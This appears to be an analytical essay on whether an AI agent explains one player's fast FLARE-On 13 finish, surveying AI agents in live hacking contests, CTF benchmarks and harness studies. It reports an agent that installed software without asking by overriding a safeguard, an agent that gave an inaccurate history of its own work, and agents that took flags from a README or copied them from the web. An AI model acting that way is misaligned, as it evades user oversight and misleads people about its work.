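The starting hour matters more when players finish this quickly. The contest opens at 8 p.m. Eastern, which is 2 a.m. in Germany, the country with the most finishers in 2023, and 3 a.m. in Israel, which had 20 finishers in 2025. It is 7 a.m. in Vietnam, which led in 2025 with 27. In a three-day race, a player who sleeps through the opening loses a small part of the time. In 2026, a German player who went to bed as usual and started at 8 a.m. would have begun six hours late, and nine people might have finished before that player had got very far. Ninth place therefore depends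 partly on who was awake and free during Friday night in Texas, as well as on ability and tools.

### The final result

It is unclear where Merket officially finished once the contest closed in October, how many others did, or how long the winner took.

The honor roll ought to settle the first of these. The FLARE team's website banner also has a space for the current champion, at one time a player called TheBadGod. In earlier years the team published its statistics around the time the contest ended. Merket's handle near the top of the 2026 honor roll would confirm the screenshot, while its absence would need an explanation, such as a disqualification or a different name. For now, ninth is his reported standing on the first night, and his final place will most likely be close to that.

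### Were the puzzles easier?

If FLARE wrote easier puzzles in 2026, strong players could have finished early without any new tools. This is plausible because the difficulty varies from year to year. The finishing rate in the easiest contest in the table was twice that in the hardest. The player behind *Sierra Flare* thought the 2025 puzzles "a bit easier" than those of 2024. That fits SuperFashi's improvement from five days to three, although 2025 also had one puzzle fewer.

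Merket reported finding one flag in a README file, which offers a little support. But FLARE-On normally includes an easy puzzle or two, and finishers spend most of their time on the later puzzles.

The size of the change is the main reason for doubt. SuperFashi's average fell from about 12 hours per puzzle in 2024 to about 8 in 2025. Merket's average was under an hour, and eight players were presumably faster. The number of puzzles was the same as in 2025, so a shorter contest cannot explain the difference. For easier puzzles to explain it, FLARE would have had to make the 2026 set dramatically easier than the 2025 set, which players had already found fairly manageable.

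The organisers' plans don't suggest that they wanted to make the 2026 contest easier. Players had asked for more malware, which is not an easy kind of puzzle. According to jstroschein, Moritz Raabe took the disguise of the seventh puzzle of 2025 from a malware sample he had analysed earlier that year, and that puzzle was one of the two that held up the player in *Sierra Flare* the longest. After a large number of players finished in 2022, the team made the next contest harder. But plans can change in a year, and only the 2026 puzzles would show what FLARE built.

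A puzzle can also be hard for a person and much easier for an agent. Kim's 10,000-file puzzle from 2025 may be an example. *Sierra Flare* describes it as not especially complex, but says some participants take much longer than others to solve it. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may recognise a method that a player would have to look up and learn. If the 2026 set had several puzzles like this, players with agents could have solved it in one night even if it was as hard as ever for someone working by hand.

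Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that AI-assisted teams also solved challenges faster outside FLARE-On, in benchmarks from the training company Hack The Box, although the top human team solved more of them.

The spread of finishing times in 2026 would be more useful than the number of finishers for telling whether the puzzles were easier or the tools were better, since both would increase the number of finishers. Easier puzzles should speed up nearly everyone, including people who work by hand, while agents should speed up only the people who use them, leaving one group that finishes in hours and another that still takes days. The contest server should have the times needed to look for that split, and a handful of write-ups from strong players who worked without AI would be nearly as good. The puzzles were probably easy if those players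 also finished overnight, but the tools are the better explanation if they again took three days or more.

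## AI agents in other live hacking competitions

By September 2026, several other contests had seen something similar to the fast finishes on FLARE-On's first night, as would be expected if better tools explain them. Most of these contests were easier than FLARE-On, though, and the change was recent. In the spring of 2025, AI agents could do well in a contest for students and still score nothing in one for experts.

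### Anthropic's entries in 2025

Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven security competitions between February and June 2025. In PicoCTF, which caters mainly to high-school students, Claude solved 32 of 41 challenges and came 297th of 10,460 teams, nearly 4,000 of which solved nothing. Its score rose most slowly while a researcher was typing the puzzles into an ordinary chat window and discussing them with Claude. It rose much faster once Claude could run the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security software.

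The same month, Claude took part in a Hack The Box contest for humans and AI agents. It solved 19 of 20 challenges and came 30th of 161 teams. The best AI agent came 20th. The researcher in charge, who was moving into a new apartment, launched Claude 32 minutes late and went back to moving while it worked. Anthropic calculates that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) notes that the contest consisted mainly of cryptography and reverse engineering, so it is the nearest early comparison with FLARE-On.

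After placing high in that contest, the agent did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied Hack The Box contest. According to Shapira, it solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th, while the other agents he lists solved between two and five.

Claude solved no challenges in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifying round, two of the hardest hacking contests. About 70 percent of PlaidCTF teams also failed to score.

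In June, Claude competed in an invitation-only contest at Airbnb for about 180 teams from technology companies. It solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th.

Claude finished fourth by picking out the easy puzzles, which an agent can do only when all the puzzles are open at once. FLARE-On unlocks its puzzles in sequence, so Merket's full score can't have come from this approach.

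### NeuroGrid, November 2025

Five months later, Hack The Box ran a much larger comparison called NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. According to its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams made at least one attempt. People supervised the agents and could redirect them, which is close to what Merket describes.

Eighty-seven AI teams and 441 human-only teams solved at least one challenge. Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI teams that solved it by the share of human teams that did, then averaged the ratios. This method gives every challenge equal weight, so one solved by 2 percent of AI teams and 1 percent of human teams counts as much as one solved by 80 and 40 percent. Among teams that solved at least one challenge,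 the solve rate was 27 percent for AI teams and 16 percent for human teams, a smaller but still considerable difference.

Among the top 5 percent of teams, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate fell to 1.69 times, but they were about four times as fast as the human teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* adds that three challenges were not solved by any AI team.

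Hack The Box calls the comparison controlled, but nobody assigned teams to either group. People who had built an agent and connected it to the contest may have been keener or more experienced than the average entrant. The human-only label also depends on trust, because organisers of an online contest cannot easily prove that a player did not consult a language model. Hack The Box sells training for both people and agents, so it has some commercial interest in concluding that the two work best together.

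### Full scores at BSidesSF

By the 2026 BSides San Francisco contest, agents could solve all the challenges. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by a player at the security firm, reports that 16 teams solved them all and that each challenge had at least 25 solves. In 2025, only the winning team had come close to a full score. The player did not think the challenges had become much easier, and thought some of the 2026 challenges would almost certainly have gone unsolved a year earlier.

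According to Include Security, the top ten teams had fully automated the work, and most challenges were solved within minutes of release. The firm does not explain how it established this for all ten teams, though the winners, Veria Labs, published their agent. Shapira found the full scores in the public standings, which list 688 teams and 52 challenges.

The player came fifth in 2025, playing alone while about half the people in the room used ChatGPT. In 2026, the player estimated that competing without a language model would have meant placing about 75th, which gives a rough idea of how far the field had advanced.

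The player ran several copies of Claude Code side by side in a virtual machine with a large collection of security tools, including Ghidra and a connector for it. The player gave each agent a one-line prompt to solve the challenge and keep track of its progress, then moved between windows, occasionally redirected an agent, and worked on some of the more interesting puzzles by hand. The player solved almost everything this way, using a subscription that cost $100 a month.

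That sum gives some idea of what Merket's run might have cost, although FLARE-On's puzzles are harder and he used a different agent. The newsroom also seems less necessary, since a player with a commercial agent, standard tools and a single sentence of instructions could already solve nearly a whole contest.

It was nowhere near enough to reach the top ten, however. Ties went to the faster team, and the leaders had software that watched for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted the flag as soon as an agent found it. Veria Labs ran different models on the same puzzle. A small, fast model handled the easiest puzzles, while a slower one reasoned for longer. Another model coordinated the agents and, when one got stuck, passed on anything useful the others had found.

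### Agents on strong human teams

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* covers the company's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a contest for corporate security teams. Teams could register accounts for AI agents, and 54 teams registered a total of 93. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75.

Fifteen teams completed every challenge, up from three in 2025 and two in 2024. The median solve came 827 minutes after the start, compared with 1,564 minutes in 2024. Hack The Box warns that the challenges, the entrants and their preparation also changed, so these figures can't isolate the effect of AI.

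The agent accounts submitted only 4.2 percent of the flags. Hack The Box's data records which account submitted a flag, not who found it, so the figure doesn't establish that people did nearly all the work, even on the teams with agents. If an agent worked out an answer and a person pasted it into the website, the person's account received the credit. Merket submitted every answer himself, so the same method would have recorded no AI contribution to his run.

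The research university KAIST and the organisers of Codegate built an "AI hacker" and entered it as a guest in the contest's finals in Seoul that July. It competed without a team, and The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026) describes it as autonomous. The Korean technology reporter 김 (2026) writes in *'코드게이트 2026' 성료...일본팀 일반부 우승* that it came 18th in the open division, a 24-hour final for which 20 teams had qualified, and second in the division for players under 19.

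Another story by 김 (2026), *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, filed on the first afternoon, put the AI in seventh place with the ranks changing constantly. The headline doesn't name the division, so the agent may have later dropped eleven places or climbed five, but in either case its early rank was a poor predictor of its final one.

The autonomous system placed 18th against some of the world's best hackers, who were also using AI. In *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 유 (2026) took the result as a sign that machines still could not match human strategy on complex problems, but the article's subheading says that skill in combining several AI models decided who won.

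### Reverse-engineering puzzles

Most contests mix several kinds of puzzle, so an agent can score well overall while being weak at reverse engineering, the kind FLARE-On sets. There is less evidence on how agents do at reverse engineering alone.

NeuroGrid offers the largest sample. The AI teams' solve rate in reverse engineering was 2.17 times the human teams' rate, one of the smaller advantages among the nine categories, and among elite teams the rates were nearly equal. In November 2025, then, a very good reverse engineer could solve about as many puzzles as an agent, but not as quickly.

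Orange and Wu report in *24 Hours, 40 Challenges* that their system of three Claude agents solved 40 of the 44 challenges at BearcatCTF 2026 in 24 hours and came 20th of 362 teams. One agent planned, another wrote and ran the code, and the third recorded techniques that had worked and shared them when a similar puzzle came up. Two of the four unsolved challenges depended on reading images, one required searching the web for clues, and one was a difficult attack on a running program. None of these sounds like reverse engineering, so the agents probably solved all seven of the contest's reverse-engineering puzzles.

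Orange and Wu call the operation unattended, but they also say they fed the challenges to the planning agent in rough order of priority, starting with the categories where they expected quick results. Although this job is small and easy to automate, "unattended" seems to mean only that nobody helped with the solving, which is looser than most readers would assume. Like Merket, they were describing their own product.

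Orange and Wu took one precaution that Merket doesn't mention. Whenever the agents solved a challenge in under three minutes, the session went through a separate audit before the flag was submitted. The audit caught an agent that had found a flag in a README file when the task was to break into a running service. Orange and Wu marked the solve as cheating in their log and told the agents to solve the challenge properly.

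One of Merket's flags also came from a README. Finding it was the intended solution if the puzzle's author put it there on purpose. An audit like this one would at least have checked whether the author did. By Orange and Wu's stricter standard, Merket's run might count as eight puzzles solved by analysis and one by reading the README.

BearcatCTF also gives a sense of how demanding a locked sequence is. An agent that solves 40 of 44 puzzles succeeds about 91 percent of the time. If it had the same chance on each of nine puzzles in a row, and the results were independent, it would complete the series with probability

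(40/44)<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.42

This overstates the agent's chances, because FLARE-On's puzzles get progressively harder. A system good enough for the top 6 percent at BearcatCTF would therefore fail to finish FLARE-On more often than not, unless a person helped it past the puzzle where it got stuck.

### Three puzzles at DawgCTF

Synthyze's *Leveraging Agentic AI Harnesses for CTF Challenges* describes an April 2026 experiment in which one player used the free harness OpenCode and a model called Big Pickle to try to solve three reverse-engineering puzzles at DawgCTF. The agent solved two of them after one or two prompts each.

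The first puzzle hid a Java program in the public records of an internet domain. Once the agent had put the pieces in order and decompiled the result, it found a checker much like the one in Project Chimera. The program XORs each character of the input with one of four keys, used in rotation, and compares the results with a stored value. The difficulty is that it writes the results as one string of 108 digits, with no spaces between the numbers.

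The string begins 145511939249997195. The agent first cut it into groups of three digits, which gave nonsense. Its final script tried every possible length for each number, kept only those that produced a printable character, and went back whenever it reached a dead end. The correct division starts like this:

| Number | Key | XOR of the two | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14551 | 14483 | 68 | D |
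| 19392 | 19361 | 97 | a |
| 4999 | 5104 | 119 | w |
| 7195 | 7292 | 103 | g |

The flags at DawgCTF begin with the contest's name, so these four letters confirm that the script is on the right track.

The second puzzle was a Pac-Man clone that revealed its flag at a score of 6,942,069. The agent found that the game derived its decryption key from the score, and calculated the key without playing. It also installed software on the player's computer without asking, overriding a safeguard to do so.

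The agent failed on the third puzzle, even though it did the decoding correctly. Contestants had to reverse a compression program whose output was a block of text, with each character standing for six binary digits. The agent recovered the rows of ones and zeros and searched them for a flag in the usual format. It found none because the rows were the pixels of an image, which the puzzle's description had mentioned. The player gave the rows to a GPT model, which wrote a short script to draw them, and the flag appeared.

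Quick checks help agents, as Merket's working loop shows, but this one misled the agent. It was looking for text that began with the right letters, and that test could not detect that the work was finished and only needed to be displayed. A person glancing at the output might have seen this in seconds. The third flag would still look the same as the other two on the scoreboard.

Synthyze also asked the agent to write a history of its work on the first puzzle. The agent spread the work over eight days, although the contest lasted three, and still wrote in places that the digits come in groups of three. RuntimeWire's agents draft most of its articles, so if Merket's account of the run relies on an agent's recollection, it could contain similar mistakes that he didn't notice.

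### The results that go unreported

One clear advantage of a live contest over a published set of test puzzles is that nobody has seen the answers. Shapira describes a study called CTFusion, in which the same agents solved 14.4 percent of the puzzles in a public collection and 6.3 percent of those in five live contests. When the researchers gave one agent web access on the public collection, its score nearly doubled, and its logs contained 63 cases in which it had copied a flag from the internet. In Merket's run, Codex could not have copied published solutions on the opening night.

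However, the scoreboard doesn't show how many scripts crashed, how many times the player restarted the agent or how many copies were running. Shapira thinks anyone reporting an AI result should disclose the number of attempts and parallel models, the tools, the limits on time and computing, and every human intervention. Merket's article omits most of these.

Teams whose agents do badly are also probably less likely to write about it. At NeuroGrid, 33 of the 120 active AI teams solved nothing. They appear in the statistics only because the organiser counted every team, and few of them are likely to have written about their result. Anthropic is an exception, having reported two contests in which Claude scored zero. FLARE-On has no such count for agents, so the number of people who tried one on the 2026 puzzles is unknown. If five hundred people had tried and nine had finished overnight, Merket's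 result would be much weaker evidence about the typical agent than if only twenty had tried.

### Was Merket's result unusual for September 2026?

| Contest | Date | What people did | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box, AI against humans (Claude) | March 2025 | started the agent | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| PlaidCTF (Claude) | April 2025 | ran repeated attempts | 0 | – |
| NeuroGrid (best AI team) | November 2025 | supervised | 32 of 36 | – |
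| BSidesSF (Veria Labs) | 2026 | built an automatic system | 52 of 52 | 1st of 688 |
| BearcatCTF (three Claude agents) | 2026 | fed in the challenges | 40 of 44 | 20th of 362 |
| FLARE-On 13 (Merket) | September 2026 | supplied files, submitted answers | 9 of 9 | 9th on the first night |

By that September, a full score with an AI agent was no longer remarkable. Sixteen teams had achieved one at BSidesSF, where most puzzles were solved within minutes. FLARE-On was harder, so Merket's result needs more explanation.

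FLARE-On is harder, though. Include Security rated the BSidesSF puzzles easy to medium and wrote that agents still could not solve most challenges in contests like DEF CON by themselves. The last FLARE-On puzzles had taken very strong players days in 2025, and none of the other contests here tested an agent on a comparable series of binaries. Based on the spring results alone, solving all nine puzzles in one night would have been a surprise.

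But results from the spring went out of date quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by early December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built. Merket competed between the spring and December, with a model he doesn't name, and that autumn's live contests provide little evidence of what AI agents could do at the time. A Korean government competition asked its finalists to build agents that could solve security problems on their own, according to *과기정통부, 2026 AI 해킹방어대회 시상식 개최* (안, 2026), but it ranked the human teams and didn't compare AI with people.

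The eight players who ranked above Merket are still the best evidence that his result was not a fluke. His run was extraordinary by the standards of earlier FLARE-On contests, but it was probably fairly typical for a capable person with a current agent who was lucky or skilled enough not to get stuck.

The format may also have helped him. Only one puzzle is open at a time, so a rival with fifty agents would gain much less from the extra agents than at BSidesSF, and someone with a single copy of Codex would have a better chance of keeping up.

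## Controlled tests of what the model and the workflow each contribute

Merket credits his workflow, but a leaderboard can't show whether he is right because players differ in model, tools, skill and free time. A controlled test changes one of these and keeps the rest the same. Researchers ran several such tests in 2025 and 2026, including a few on reverse engineering alone.

### How a CTF benchmark works

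A benchmark is a fixed set of puzzles that every agent attempts under the same conditions. The researcher puts each puzzle and the usual tools in a container, a sealed-off environment that is easy to wipe afterwards. The agent works until it submits an answer or runs out of time or money, and a program outside the container checks the answer. *CrackMeBench* (David, 2026) gives agents a plain command line and no network connection, so they can't look up the solution.

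Agents rarely work the same way twice, so careful researchers run each puzzle several times. The basic score, pass@1, is the share of attempts that succeed. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If an agent solved a puzzle in *c* of *n* attempts, the usual estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. An agent that solves a puzzle once in four attempts has a pass@1 of 25 percent, a pass@2 of 50 percent and a pass@4 of 100 percent.

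Three well-known benchmarks reuse puzzles from old contests. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang et al., 2025) lists 91 usable puzzles in InterCode-CTF, which comes from a high-school contest, and 27 of them involve reverse engineering. It lists 192 in the university-level NYU CTF Bench, including 51 on reverse engineering, and 40 in Cybench, which draws on professional contests and has only six.

Benchmark scores go out of date quickly. In August 2025, the best model that Zhuo and colleagues trained solved 13.5 percent of NYU CTF Bench and 17.5 percent of Cybench, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In April 2026, the best of eight models tested in *CREBench*, a set of 432 puzzles about cryptographic programs, recovered 59 percent of the flags. It scored 64 out of 100 overall, compared with 92 for human experts.

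Zhang describes a harder test called SRE-Bench. The researchers took 19 private programs averaging about 17,000 lines and compiled and disguised them in different ways to make 262 binaries. To solve a binary, an agent has to complete all six of its tasks.

### Several models in one harness

The SRE-Bench researchers ran eight models in the same simple harness, with the same tools and limits. Five of them show the range:

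| Model | Binaries fully solved | Mean score (of 6) | Cost per binary | Minutes per binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 5.55 | $13.50 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 3.69 | $42.50 | 88 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 2.58 | $34.70 | 123 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 1.02 | $17.80 | 46 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0.21 | $26.60 | 149 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come from the same company, and changing only the model raised the solve rate from 4 percent to 82 percent. The higher rate covers only 181 of Astra's 262 runs, because Astra often refused tasks on safety grounds. Over all 262 binaries, Astra solved 57 percent, still far more than GPT-5.5.

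The models' scores differed even more on disguised code. Disguising otherwise identical binaries cut GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32, but lowered Astra's by only 0.10. FLARE-On puzzles also use disguised code, so the choice of model could easily decide whether an agent finishes the contest.

The researchers also ran OpenAI's models in Codex itself, without safeguards or a spending limit. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons, from medium to the maximum increased the share of binaries it solved per attempt from 5.8 percent to 55.8 percent. Merket doesn't disclose which model or reasoning effort he used, and either could matter more than any instructions he wrote.

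At Astra's average pace, nine binaries would take about 2 hours and 42 minutes. FLARE-On's puzzles are different, but that pace makes a one-night finish plausible without any special method.

### Changing only the instructions

The study closest to Merket's claim kept the harness and tools fixed and changed the prompt. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles, 27 from the high-school contest picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. Four of the models were run with three sets of extra instructions as well as the standard prompt.

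One set, called a ledger, told the agent to keep a running list of established facts and open hypotheses. ReAct made it write out its reasoning before each action. Reflexion made it explain why an attempt had failed and use the explanation in the next one. On the easy picoCTF puzzles, the four versions were within three points of each other. The NYU puzzles gave these solve rates:

| Model | Standard prompt | Ledger | ReAct | Reflexion |
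|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.3% | 55.2% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (a model) | 27.6% | 31.0% | 36.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 33.9% | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.9% | 27.1% | 45.8% | 37.3% |
| Average | 37.2% | 36.8% | 44.7% | 41.8% |

The ledger most resembles Merket's practice of asking one question at a time and ioma8's table of hypotheses. It helped two models and hurt the other two, and on average it made no difference. But the agents didn't have to keep the list, whereas ioma8 makes the agent save it to disk and run an experiment for every entry. ReAct did better, gaining seven or eight points on average. Codex already alternates between model output and tool calls, so its users may get part of that gain without asking for it.

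These are single attempts, and a difference of seven points is only about four puzzles, so some of the variation is probably luck.

The agents' behaviour supports Merket better. In successful runs, they tended to move from reading the code to writing a program that solved the puzzle, while in failed runs they repeated commands and reread the same code. Merket's loop pushes an agent toward writing such a program. But the agents may have written solvers because they already understood the puzzle, in which case telling a confused agent to write one would achieve little. On the NYU puzzles, agents recognised the main algorithm in 76 percent of solved runs and 46 percent of unsolved ones. Raising the budget from $3 to $5 per puzzle turned only 14 percent of Opus 4.7's failures into successes.

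### One model in several harnesses

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran three Claude models in four harnesses on 17 new puzzles from a university contest. Three of the puzzles involved reverse engineering, and the number after the slash in the table is how many of those three were solved.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
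|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 / 2 | 10 / 1 | 3 / 0 |
| Claude Code | 11 / 2 | 8 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| NYU agent | 7 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Cybench agent | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Average solve rates varied about as much across the four harnesses (12 to 49 percent) as across the three models (15 to 49 percent). But most of the harness gap comes from the two lowest-scoring harnesses, both research agents, which gave the models unfamiliar substitutes for ordinary commands or a fixed set of tools. Claude Code, a commercial product, had only three fewer solves than the best harness, out of a possible 51.

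Merket started with Codex, a commercial agent much like Claude Code, so he had already avoided the worst harnesses. It is unclear how much he could add to a good one. Three puzzles are too few to settle this for reverse engineering, but Haiku 3.5 solved none of them with any harness.

Tests on ordinary programming also show that the harness affects scores, but unevenly. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9 percent in a standardised harness and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 23.2 to 38.8 percent for the older GPT-4o in different harnesses, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The harnesses were not the same for each model, so the narrower range only weakly suggests that stronger models depend less on them. According to *When Agents Fail*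 (2026), changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models, so a workflow that suits one model may not suit another.

### People with and without AI

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to reverse-engineer two small programs, RPC and Secrets. Each person could use a language model on one of the programs, chosen at random. The researchers scored the written explanations and divided each score by the time taken. With the model, novices roughly doubled their rate and matched the experts, who did not improve significantly. The models were chat models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, that answered questions inside the decompiler but did not work on their own.

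*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) later tested nine models on the same programs, all as agents in one harness. The models had no human help, and the prompt described the puzzle without suggesting a strategy.

| | RPC (of 7) | Secrets (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
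| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The three leading models took about 11 minutes per program. The best people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets, and some of them may have had help from a chat model.

A better workflow helped Gemma 4, a weaker model. Its score on RPC rose from 3.2 to 6.8 when the researchers gave it the whole decompiled program at once instead of having it request functions one by one. The leading commercial models showed no significant gain as a group, although two of the three were already close to full marks. Both programs are also under 500 lines, much smaller than a difficult FLARE-On puzzle.

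A skilled person can still help a strong agent solve puzzles it has failed. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the proprietary agent failed five puzzles, then solved two of them after its developers gave it hints. One was a reverse-engineering puzzle whose program opened a graphical window. The agent had only a command line and used up its budget trying to run the program. A person with reverse-engineering experience told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the program. The developers did not report a second unaided attempt, so the agent might have solved one of the two anyway. Merket's account does not rule out this kind of help, which would come from neither the model nor the workflow.

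### The case for each side

Four days after Merket's article appeared, *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026), by a researcher at the security company Quarkslab, took a similar position. "The edge isn't the AI model," Lair wrote, but how people assemble the system around it. Quarkslab's harness divides the search for software flaws into exploration, analysis, validation and exploitation, and a researcher checks the important steps. Lair argues that agents produce many plausible findings and that a researcher can waste hours on each false one, so a workflow that filters them preserves the researcher's attention, the scarcest resource.

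That is a good argument for Quarkslab's job. But Lair demonstrates the harness on one large program and doesn't report what the same model would find without it, so the comparison between the harness and the model is untested.

Benkraouda and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that results depend mainly on the base model and only secondarily on prompting. Three of the nine agents in *Humans vs. Machines* matched the best people without any advice on strategy, while the other six, using the same harness, did not. Include Security also found that Claude Code and Codex could solve everything at BSidesSF except a few puzzles that required searching public sources.

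The disagreement is partly due to the different tasks. Quarkslab has to establish whether a finding is real, but a FLARE-On puzzle usually checks the answer itself, so a validation stage adds much less. For a contest like Merket's, the evidence suggests that the model matters more than the workflow, provided the player starts with a decent harness.

### Published solutions and certain answers

Most benchmark puzzles come from old contests, so a model's training data may include the solutions. Benkraouda and colleagues tested this by asking models for flags without giving them the binaries. Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF puzzles, but no model did so for any NYU puzzle. The researchers also renamed the NYU puzzles each model had solved and ran that model on them again. Opus 4.7 failed about 8 percent of them and GPT-5 failed 30 percent. Some of those failures are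 unrelated to memorization, because an agent that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time.

A model can benefit as much from already knowing a program's code as from already knowing the solution. The SRE-Bench researchers changed about 200 lines of a public compression program, and GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions for under $3 each. With a newly written program of realistic size, it solved three of eight at about $24 each.

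Even on brand-new puzzles, Codex may have benefited from old write-ups, because a model can learn methods from them as well as answers. Zhuo and colleagues turned 6,188 write-ups into simulated solving sessions and trained an open model on them. The model's average score over the three benchmarks rose from 20.3 to 33.4 percent, even though the training data excluded write-ups from the contests in those benchmarks. FLARE has published solutions for years, so a model could have learned the habits of its puzzle writers, and Merket would have had that advantage with or without his workflow.

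Benchmarks also have known answers that can be checked with certainty, so they are a better guide to FLARE-On than to real malware. In Codex, without safeguards or a spending limit, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0 percent of SRE-Bench's binaries per attempt and 99.2 percent in at least one of four attempts. As Zhang points out, someone still has to recognise which attempt is right, and a malware analyst has no grader to check the answers.

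FLARE-On's contest server does that job, which makes a large difference over nine locked puzzles. By the same arithmetic as for BearcatCTF, an agent that solves 88 percent of puzzles would have a 0.88<sup>9</sup>, or about 32 percent, chance of solving all nine with one attempt each. Instructions that added seven percentage points per puzzle would raise that chance to 63 percent, so even a modest workflow gain would be useful in a locked sequence. Allowing four attempts per puzzle, without new instructions, would raise it from 32 to 93 percent.

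### The comparison that would test Merket's explanation

A direct test would run the same agent on the same nine challenges with and without Merket's instructions. The model version, reasoning effort, tools and spending limit would stay the same, and every run would start on a clean machine. Anyone involved would have to give the agent the same help in both conditions, or none. The researcher should also start each challenge separately, because the contest unlocks them in order and an agent that failed the fourth would never reach the last five.

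*SkillBuffBench* (2026) provides a template for these tests. It measures what skills (reusable instruction files for an agent) contribute across 11 models and four harnesses, including Codex. It compares harnesses only on the same model, and models only in the same harness.

With one run of each version, a score of nine against eight could easily be luck. Ten runs of each would give 90 attempts per version. If both versions solved nearly everything, the researcher could still compare time and cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), three harnesses had pass rates within eight points of each other on 50 programming tasks, but the tokens (the units of text that models process) used per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Merket's workflow might likewise have made the run faster or cheaper without changing how many puzzles Codex could solve. A third version, using ioma8's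 free instructions, would show whether Merket's had any advantage over what was already available.

This test would have been easiest to run on the first night, before anyone could publish a solution. Now that the contest has closed, a researcher would need to block web access and use a model whose training ended before the write-ups appeared. Nobody appears to have run the test, and Merket has not published the instructions needed for it.

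## What organisers and players say about AI and contest rankings

FLARE-On has a single leaderboard, which doesn't separate players who read the code themselves from players who gave the files to an AI agent. In the months before Merket's run, organisers of several other contests were trying to decide whether such a ranking still meant anything.

### Did FLARE-On allow AI?

It is unclear what the 2026 rules said about AI, and nothing suggests that Merket broke them. Mandiant's 2024 rules are the nearest guide, and their clauses on eligibility, restrictions and entrants' promises don't mention AI. They forbade players to register twice, attack the contest website or interfere with other contestants. The general description of the contest gave the goal as finding "a legal way" to extract each key, which leaves the choice of tools open.

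Mandiant seems to have written its rules on outside help with people in mind. Teams could not win prizes, and players could not pass the puzzle files to other people or make them available over a network for several computers to use at once. Codex sends some of what it reads to OpenAI's servers, but the network clause looks like a ban on redistributing the puzzles rather than a rule about AI.

Nobody on the FLARE team, including Harbour, appears to have said publicly whether players may use agents. The team clearly accepts automation, since Kim meant the 10,000-file puzzle to force competitors toward it, according to Behind the Binary's *10,000 DLLs and Too Much Math*. At least one leading player, SuperFashi, openly described using an AI model on Project Chimera.

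Even if agents were allowed, it is unclear what the ranking measures. Harbour wrote in 2024 that the contest gives individual players puzzles "to test their ability" and a chance to enter the hall of fame. If an agent does most of the solving, the player's rank partly reflects the agent's ability.

### The argument that rankings have lost their meaning

*The CTF scene is dead*, an essay from May 2026, makes the bluntest case against the rankings. Its author started playing in 2021, won a 48-hour solo contest in two hours on the first attempt, and later joined TheHackersCrew, an international team that regularly placed in the top ten until the end of 2025.

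In the author's account, the change came in stages. After GPT-4 came out, players could paste many medium-difficulty puzzles into a chat window and get the flag back, but the hard puzzles still decided who won. Claude Opus 4.5 then solved nearly all the medium puzzles and some of the hard ones. Claude Code made it easy to write a program that fetched every puzzle from the contest server and started an agent on each. A team could let this run for an hour and then work on whatever remained. By the time GPT-5.5 came out, agents could solve some puzzles that Hack The Box rates "Insane", its top difficulty.

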